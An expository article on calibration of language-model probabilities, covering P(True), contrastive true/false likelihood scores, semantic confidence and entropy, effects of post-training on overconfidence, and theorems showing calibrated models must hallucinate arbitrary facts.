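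True/false questions test that separate judgement. On answers written by people, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, especially with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall.

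They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. These predictions estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, whereas P(True) estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct.

P(True) is still a text prediction, the probability that the label "True" would come next in a document of this kind. If the quizzes in the training data mark "Sydney" as correct, a model that predicts them well will give "True" a high probability after that answer. But people who write answer keys probably check their facts more often than people who post on forums, so the true/false format may work partly because it resembles the text of careful writers.

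### Comparing a factual and a non-factual condition

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, turn this around and ask how probable the claim is given the label. They compute the claim's likelihood after "The following statement is factually true:" and again after "The following statement is factually false:". Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into a probability of truth. For a claim y,

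P(true | y) = P(y | true) × P(true) / [P(y | true) × P(true) + P(y | false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the prior, the share of true claims among those under consideration. The corresponding formula for P(false | y) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(true | y) / P(false | y) = [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

The odds that the claim is true are thus the ratio of its two likelihoods times the prior odds. Nobody knows the real likelihoods, so Srey and colleagues substitute the model's. With invented likelihoods and a prior of 0.5, the calculation for Australia might look like this:

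| Claim | Likelihood after "true" | Likelihood after "false" | Ratio | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 |

The sentence about Sydney is more likely than the one about Canberra in both conditions, even after the words "factually true". But when the label changes to "false", the Sydney sentence becomes twice as likely, while the Canberra sentence becomes a quarter as likely. Anything that raises a sentence's likelihood by the same factor in both conditions, such as common words, cancels in the ratio.

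Srey and colleagues derive from this a limit on the calibration error, in a version that averages squared gaps and then takes the root. They assume a correct prior and suppose that the model's errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

calibration error ≤ σ / (2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9. But if the label had no effect on a model's probabilities, every ratio would be 1 and every claim would get 0.5. On a set where half the claims are true, this model would be like forecaster A.

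The result also depends on the prior. If only one in ten of the claims were true, the prior odds would be 1/9, and the claim about Canberra would have odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but kept a prior of 0.5. The ECE, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the claims are true, rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Using the right prior brought it down to as little as 0.04. The AUROC stayed the same, because changing the prior shifts the probability of every claim without changing their order.

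The scores that Srey and colleagues report differ from the output of Bayes' rule because they divide the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by the number of tokens in the claim and average the result over five pairs of prompts. If the sentence about Canberra has eight tokens, its log ratio of ln 4 = 1.39 becomes 0.17, and its probability of truth drops from 0.80 to 0.54. Dividing by length keeps long claims from getting extreme values merely because they are long, but it also pulls all the probabilities towards 0.5.

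### Results in eight languages

Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short statements about six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. The statements are in eight languages, and each has a translation in all the others. They used both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

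They compared the contrastive score with nine others. Six of these use the model's ordinary probabilities, two are versions of P(True), and one uses the same contrast but gives only a verdict of true or false. Some of the results, averaged over models and prompts, are:

| Score | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | English AUROC | Hindi AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.129 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
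| Negative log-likelihood | 0.299 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| P(True), relative to P(False) | 0.206 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Contrastive score | 0.115 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The log-likelihood isn't a probability of truth, so its ECE depends on how Srey and colleagues rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the rescaling, is 0.73 in English, well above chance. Raw likelihood therefore carries some information about truth, at least for short statements, where differences in length and style probably matter less than in ordinary text. Contrasting the likelihood after "true" with the likelihood after "false" adds more information. Averaged over the languages, the AUROC was 0.63 for the first alone, 0.60 for the second alone, and 0.69 for the two combined. Comparing P(True) with P(False) also helps a lot, presumably because models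 put varying amounts of probability on continuations that are neither label.

The contrastive score has the lowest mean ECE, but maximum sequence probability has a lower ECE in six of the eight languages. The contrastive score's mean is lower because of Hindi and Thai, where it barely separates true statements from false ones. Its ECE is 0.06 in Hindi, much better than the 0.16 in English, but its AUROC is only 0.58, against 0.78 in English. Its Brier score in Hindi is 0.248, close to the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Choosing a language by ECE would therefore favor Hindi, even though the scores there barely distinguish true statements from false ones.

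Neither way of asking about truth is always better. For base models with a plain prompt, P(True) relative to P(False) had a mean AUROC of 0.78 and the contrastive score had 0.74. For post-trained models with a prompt in chat format, the means fell to 0.55 and 0.65. But the ECE of the contrastive score improved from 0.14 to 0.09, so here too calibration and discrimination moved in opposite directions.

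The English and Hindi statements are translations of each other, so the gap between the two languages means that the score depends on the sentence as well as on what it says. Srey and colleagues narrowed this gap by further training a Qwen-3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, moving its log ratio for each Hindi statement towards the one for the English translation, without telling it which statements were true. On statements held back from this training, the AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. The model's English probabilities therefore carried information about truth that its Hindi probabilities did not reflect before the training. Because a weak score from likelihoods in one language doesn't prove that the model lacks this information, some researchers look for it in the model's internal activity instead.

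Likelihoods can therefore help to sort true statements from false ones, but how well they do so depends on what a model can learn from the training text. The reference works in the invented corpus mostly give "Canberra", and a prompt that asks for facts can make the model's predictions more like those works. If they had given "Sydney" instead, the same prompt would probably have favoured the error. A model might still get the answer right from related passages, such as reports that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, but only if its training had led it to connect them with the question.

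## Why the sampled answers of base models are calibrated

The scores in the last section are all computed for a sentence that someone has already written. Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. For base models, these frequencies are often well calibrated, although pretraining doesn't directly optimize for this.

### Counting answers by meaning

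Suppose someone asks a base model for the capital of Australia 50 times. The software picks each token at random, so the replies vary. Some read "Canberra" and others "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". A program, often another language model, puts replies with the same meaning into one group:

| Meaning of the reply | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 34 | 0.68 |
| Sydney | 13 | 0.26 |
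| Melbourne | 3 | 0.06 |

The share of the largest group, here 0.68, is the model's semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the largest group as the model's answer and compare it with a reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if its most common answer is correct for 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

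The count estimates the total probability of all the strings that mean Canberra, so it doesn't matter how the model divides probability among the wordings. With 50 replies the standard error is about 0.07, so a second batch could easily give 0.62 or 0.74.

The leading answer's share of a batch also slightly overestimates the probability of the model's most probable answer. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, one will usually lead in a batch of 50 by luck, and the leading answer's share averages 0.56. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the answer from one batch and measuring its share in another. This method gives too low an estimate when the answer chosen from the first batch isn't the model's most probable one. Both errors shrink with more replies.

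Semantic confidence has a forerunner in semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used to find questions that a model answers arbitrarily. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, with nothing changed but the random draw. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten replies per question and grouped two replies together if each implied the other. They then computed

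Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. A simple version uses the group's share of the replies, and it works about as well as one that uses the token probabilities. The 50 replies about Australia have an entropy of 0.78. It would be 0 if they all agreed and 1.10 if they split evenly three ways.

Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wordings and 0.698 for a version of P(True). But deciding which answers to group together takes judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the program counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

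An entropy of 0.78 can't be compared with a frequency, because it isn't a probability. Semantic confidence is on the right scale for a test of calibration, but it isn't quite a credence. It merges different wordings of the answer but not of the question, and a credence in a proposition shouldn't depend on how the question is phrased. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared six replies to one wording of a question with one reply to each of six paraphrases. The paraphrases gave uncertainty scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones, so a model's spread of answers depends partly on the phrasing of the question.

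### An improvement that training should find

The pretraining penalty applies to tokens, not meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why it might still lead to semantic calibration.

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on many questions, but its most common answer matches the reference on only 60% of them. We could change the model so that, whenever its confidence is 70%, the probability of every string in the largest group is multiplied by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3. This gives the largest group 60% of the probability and the rest 40%. For the 60% of questions where the reference answer is in the largest group, the model's penalty rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154. For the other 40%, it falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the model now predicts the reference answers slightly better. The adjustment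 doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong.

The same reasoning works at any level of confidence. Let c be the model's confidence and a the share of questions on which its most common answer matches the reference. Multiply the probability of each string in the largest group by e^τ, where τ is a number we can choose, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

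ln(1 − c + c × e^τ) − a × τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than a, and a slightly negative τ lowers the penalty. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive τ does. When c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no other value of τ gives a lower penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated on a distribution of questions and reference answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its average loss on that distribution. The adjustment may use a different τ for each level of confidence, but it must treat all questions at the same level alike. The result depends on log loss being a proper scoring rule, but not on grouping replies by meaning. If we grouped them by first letter, the theorem would link calibration about first letters to adjustments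 of first letters. A more general version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

The second step is the conjecture that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. It builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, in which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor is close to calibrated if no simple correction of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. They thought that well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition, even though trained networks are rarely the best possible predictors. Later work gives the conjecture some support by showing, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from them.

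One reason for doubt is that some image classifiers are severely overconfident, even though developers train them with log loss too. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. People who train classifiers care about the number of errors, and often keep training while the loss on new images rises.

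The third step is about which adjustments are easy. A language model produces a reply one token at a time, so it can only make a group of replies less probable by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose the adjustment from 70% to 60% applies to the question about Australia, and the model can begin its reply in three ways (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability | Chance that the reply ends up meaning Canberra | Adjusted probability |
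|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

A reply that begins with "The" hasn't named a city yet, so the model has to make that part of the adjustment later, after "The capital of Australia is". Even to set the first token's probabilities correctly, the model needs its overall confidence of 70% before it has written anything, since a question with 90% confidence might call for a different adjustment. At each later point, it also needs the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group.

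Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities from these quantities, so the adjustment is easy to represent, but they haven't proved that training would find it. The quantities concern only what the model is likely to reply, so the model could have them without any information about which reply is correct. They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training text if it can easily learn to predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone.

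### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the rule in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for either a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question.

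Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Calibration did not depend on size or improve with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Small models get fewer questions right, but their answers are also more scattered, to a degree that matches their lower accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated.

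Forecaster A was perfectly calibrated while giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so good calibration in a weak model is less surprising. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence varies between questions, so a semantically calibrated model may still be unable to tell the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

Reasoning before answering often spoiled the calibration in mathematics. Base models were calibrated when they answered at once, but underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned first. A model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so the rule of thumb gives no reason to expect calibration. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a modest margin. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 contain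 assorted slips, the semantic confidence is 0.6. That matches the chance that a single reply picked at random is right, but it understates how likely the most common answer is to be right.

A more direct test was whether models could learn to predict their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and gave each a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. For each school problem, they took 50 replies from the base model, kept only the final answers, and trained the adapter to produce the same spread of answers immediately after the question. In the reasoning condition, the adapted model had to give the number that the base model would have reached by reasoning, but without going through the steps.

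The models whose answers were easy to predict in this way were also the well-calibrated ones. The test needs no answer key, so it could be used to judge whether a model is likely to be calibrated on questions whose answers nobody knows. But the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and reply style on one set of problems, and much of the contrast is between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, is perhaps the most informative case. When it answered in sentences, its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, even though it was a base model answering directly.

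### What post-training changes

Many post-trained models in the study were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves.

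Nakkiran and colleagues compared two post-training methods using three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same log loss as pretraining to sample conversations. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The first two versions were better calibrated than the third, which was clearly miscalibrated. Since all three share a base model, the comparison suggests that the kind of loss affects calibration more than whether the model was trained to follow instructions, although it covers only one family of models.

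A short calculation shows why rewards encourage overconfidence. Suppose that on some type of question a model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right 40% of the time, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives its favourite with probability q, the expected reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

This is 0.52 when q is 0.6, the calibrated value, and 0.6 when q is 1. The best policy is therefore to give the favourite answer every time. All 50 replies would then agree, giving a semantic confidence of 1 with an accuracy of 60%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes the same tendency in standard reinforcement learning methods. These methods limit how far each update can move the model, but after many updates even an answer with a slight advantage can end up with nearly all the probability.

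*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked this during training. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers raised the average confidence of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model reasoned more accurately but also became more overconfident. Training for human preferences may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the explanation that such training concentrates probability on one answer and neglects others that might be correct.

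Overconfident scores can still rank answers well, as forecaster C's badly calibrated scores did. Xie and colleagues tested five post-trained models on seven tasks. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer label, or of "Yes" when they asked a model whether its answer was correct. The average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, but the average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues also used post-trained models for their main comparison, and the spread of sampled answers still helped to identify errors. But reward training may weaken the ranking too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it narrowed the gap between the average probabilities a Llama model gave to its correct and incorrect responses.

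Some of the damage is reversible. Xie and colleagues took a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and gave it supervised fine-tuning on the seven kinds of task. For the harder tasks, they trained it on its own correct solutions. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Changing the temperature takes less computation. The software divides all the token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested seven definitions of semantic confidence, including the plain share of replies, and found that tuning the temperature improved all of them.

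### Calibrated to the text

In the theorem, an answer is "correct" if it matches the reference text, which during pretraining is whatever the writer wrote next. In the invented corpus about Australia, 690 of the 800 forum posts continue with "Sydney". A model that has learned this will answer "Sydney" about 86% of the time when the prompt looks like a forum post. Its semantic confidence of 0.86 is calibrated because it matches how often the forum posts continue with "Sydney", even though that answer is false.

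Calibration to the text implies calibration to the truth only to the extent that the text is true. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers to a group of questions and perfectly calibrated against an answer key, so that 80% of its answers match the key. If 5% of the key's answers are false, then between 75% and 85% of the model's answers are true, because only on that 5% can an answer match the key and be false, or differ from it and be true. If 40% of the key's answers were false, the share of true answers could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It could not be higher, because a model that matches the key on 80% of the questions must repeat at least half of the key's errors. The base models in the tests were well calibrated against keys for trivia and mathematics, which are presumably mostly accurate. Those results are therefore evidence of calibration to the truth on such questions, but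 not on subjects about which people often write falsehoods.

Strictly, the argument also requires the model to have been trained on the same distribution of questions and answers as the test, but no developer pretrains a model only on school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that the training text is so large and varied that models behave as if they had been trained on each of the test sets. They add that a model can be calibrated on several sets at once if it can also easily identify which set a question belongs to. This is probably easy for the four sets they used, since a trivia question looks quite different from an algebra problem.

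A base model would find it much harder to adjust its confidence on TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues name this dataset as an exception, where they would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated. The model would have to distinguish such questions from ordinary trivia, and it would need training text in which true answers follow them.

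In the extreme case, the training text is the model's own output. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) explains that log-loss training on exact samples from the model has no effect on average, because the model already matches that text perfectly. In practice, the training often makes the model more confident because developers go over the same samples more than once and leave out the least probable tokens. Most of the increase came from the repetition. Neither the samples nor the repetition adds information about whether the answers are true.

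Sampling more replies doesn't help detect errors that a model has learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary answers, and they note that it misses these consistent mistakes. Wang and colleagues make the same point about semantic confidence, which can be 1 for a model that is wrong in every reply.

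## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A model that answers "Sydney" because forum posts say so is repeating an error in its training text. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for some kinds of fact, a model that closely matches its training text must produce falsehoods of its own, even if every statement in that text is true. They call plausible false statements hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

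### Facts that follow from no rule

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. If someone posts online that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, that fact is arbitrary because nobody could work it out from other text. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

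A good predictor of text should give some probability to many combinations of person, dish, place and day, because people will keep posting about lunches, including ones it has no record of. These probabilities are useful for suggesting words on a phone, since "sandwich" is a sensible suggestion after "tuna". But if the predictor samples whole posts from the same probabilities, nearly all the new ones will be false.

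Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each states at most one arbitrary fact, and all the facts are true. There are far more plausible falsehoods than truths, and the training text gives no clue as to which of the unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, it is very likely that

share of generated statements that are false ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

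The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for statements depart from how often the statements occur in real text. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunch posts it writes. In general, the minimum rate of false statements can't be much higher than the monofact rate, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate doesn't exceed it.

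### Why facts that appear once matter

Facts that appear only once in the training text aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong, because it can memorise them. They matter because their share can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out. The estimate comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a collection of N documents that each report one fact, a fact found in only one document would be new to someone who had read the other N − 1. The share of documents with such a fact therefore estimates the chance that the next document will report something new.

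In symbols, if a fact has probability q of appearing in any one document, the chance that it is missing from all N documents and then appears in the next is q(1 − q)^N. Its expected contribution to the monofact rate is q(1 − q)^(N−1). For a rare fact, the two are almost equal.

Kalai and colleagues apply a version of this count to questions. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training items. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. Suppose 100 items give birthdays, with 20 people appearing once and 10 people appearing eight times each. The singleton rate is 20/100 = 0.2, even though two thirds of the people appear only once. The next item then has about a 20% chance of giving the birthday of someone new.

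Developers usually remove duplicates from their training text, which leaves more facts appearing only once. Turing's estimate assumes independent draws, so counting these facts after deduplication would exaggerate how much is missing from the text.

### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues derive their result by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of recognising them. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and let p̂ be the model's distribution. Each plausible statement belongs either to V, the set of valid statements, or to E, the set of false ones.

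The recognition task is a test in which half the statements come from p and the other half are picked at random from E. The model becomes a classifier if we accept a statement whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the test statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
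- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements above the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's output and real text fall in T.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, and the first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. But the classifier accepts it because the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err.

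Second, the classifier may reject a valid statement. Valid statements from p make up half the test, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the share of these mistakes. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

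For questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose the training data contains the birthdays of the people in 80% of the questions, and a model assigns each of these dates probability 1. For the other 20%, where the data omits the person's birthday, the model assigns each of the 365 possible dates probability 1/365. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses a model of this kind.

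The threshold is 1/364, since each question has 364 wrong dates. The classifier accepts all the dates the model has learned and rejects every date for the other people, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half of the test items for 20% of the questions, so err_iiv is 0.1. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model's answers and the real ones are both above the threshold 80% of the time, so δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 = 0.195. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199.

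### Why training keeps δ small

Training should keep δ small for the same reason that it favours semantic calibration. Suppose 80% of real text is above the threshold, but a model generates such text 90% of the time. Making all the statements in T slightly less probable would lower the average log loss, and such adjustments keep helping until δ is zero. Here too, the argument assumes that the network can approximate the adjustment and that training finds it. Developers can also check δ directly by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the threshold.

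### The birthday bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound that depends on the singleton rate sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training items, which in this example are statements about birthdays. The third term allows for luck in which items the training data happens to include. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the result depends heavily on N:

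| | N = 100,000 | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.329 | 0.015 |
| Minimum error rate | −0.135 | 0.180 |

With 100 million items, at least 18% of the model's answers are false. With 100,000, the lower bound is negative, so it places no limit on the error rate. This doesn't mean that the model trained on less data makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate below sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, which is 20.1% for 100 million items. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve with that many items is therefore between about 18% and 20%.

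The bound is also uninformative for the capitals of countries, which appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. Language models rarely get capitals wrong. They have much more trouble with birthdays and dates of death that appear in only a single obituary.

References to books and articles don't fit this pattern. Authors and publishers list them in many places, so few should be singletons, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the networks are poor at storing such details. Their first inequality covers this case too, because it applies whatever the cause of the classifier's mistakes. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong,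 however much text it was trained on.

### What "calibrated" means here

Calibration in these theorems compares how often the model generates a statement with how often people write it. Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the average probability of the statements in real text. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would be calibrated, although it would contain no information about the language. Like forecaster A, it has a single group, and the average in that group is right. The condition δ = 0 is weaker still, because it concerns only one threshold.

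A model can violate this condition even if its confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the birthday model says "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it hasn't learned, and gives the other dates correctly and with full confidence. The real text has dates where the model writes "I don't know", so only 80% of the responses in the real text are above the threshold, compared with all of the model's. That makes δ 0.2. Subtracting δ from the bound leaves zero, and the model makes no errors.

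This example shows what Kalai and colleagues mean when they write that post-trained models "should be poorly calibrated". A good assistant departs from its training text by declining to answer where a writer would have given a fact. Their remark does not justify an assistant claiming 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

OpenAI therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. Its preprint gives the example of a program that could answer some questions from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Strictly, even a base model could avoid errors by reproducing random training documents. But it would give any new document zero probability, making the log loss infinite, so pretraining pushes models away from this solution.

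Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. The theorem already allows for such replies, and a calibrated model gives them only as often as they appear in that text. Post-training can teach a model to give them more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which reward guessing work against this.

### Experiments on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the three quantities in Kalai and Vempala's inequality vary together. They started with very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. A record lists an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. A typical error would combine a real actor and film with the wrong director.

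As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. If the models had stayed calibrated, the inequality would require a steeper rise, but their miscalibration also increased. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and didn't check it strictly.

They then kept the monofact rate fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some records twice. Doing this for about 6% of the records halved the share of false output in some cases. When they counted all the records twice, the effect disappeared, because the relative frequencies did not change.

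Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. For T5-small, trained on a set with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training reduced false statements by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving with ordinary training. Miao and Kearns think the repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it generates doubtful ones less often. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

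In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition instead increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum possible error rate but can still raise the actual rate. The experiments support the link between rare facts and false statements, but they don't show that making a large model less calibrated would make it more truthful.

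### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They found that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, what matters is whether the model ever says anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from the training text. Because that text is assumed to be entirely true, any false statement must be new, so a model that hallucinates must have an innovation rate above zero.

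A model that gives probability to statements absent from its training text almost certainly gives some to falsehoods. Suppose there are at most K true statements, and |U| statements are absent from the training text. If nothing distinguishes the true ones among these, each has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. So if a model gives any probability to one of them, that statement is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. Das and Srivastava also bound how much of the new output is false. For example, if K/|U| is 1 in 10,000 and 5% of a model's output is new, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the new output is false. The bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and it doesn't weaken as the training text grows.

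However, a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the training text might contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked what they counted as hallucination. But the judges in this experiment decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

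The assumption that the training text gives no clue about unseen statements is also too strong for many subjects. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that it leaves almost no room for discovery, yet language models have contributed to discoveries, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Kalai and Vempala excluded systematic facts such as mathematical ones, but Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that many scientific hypotheses are neither systematic nor arbitrary, because existing data makes some more plausible without settling them.

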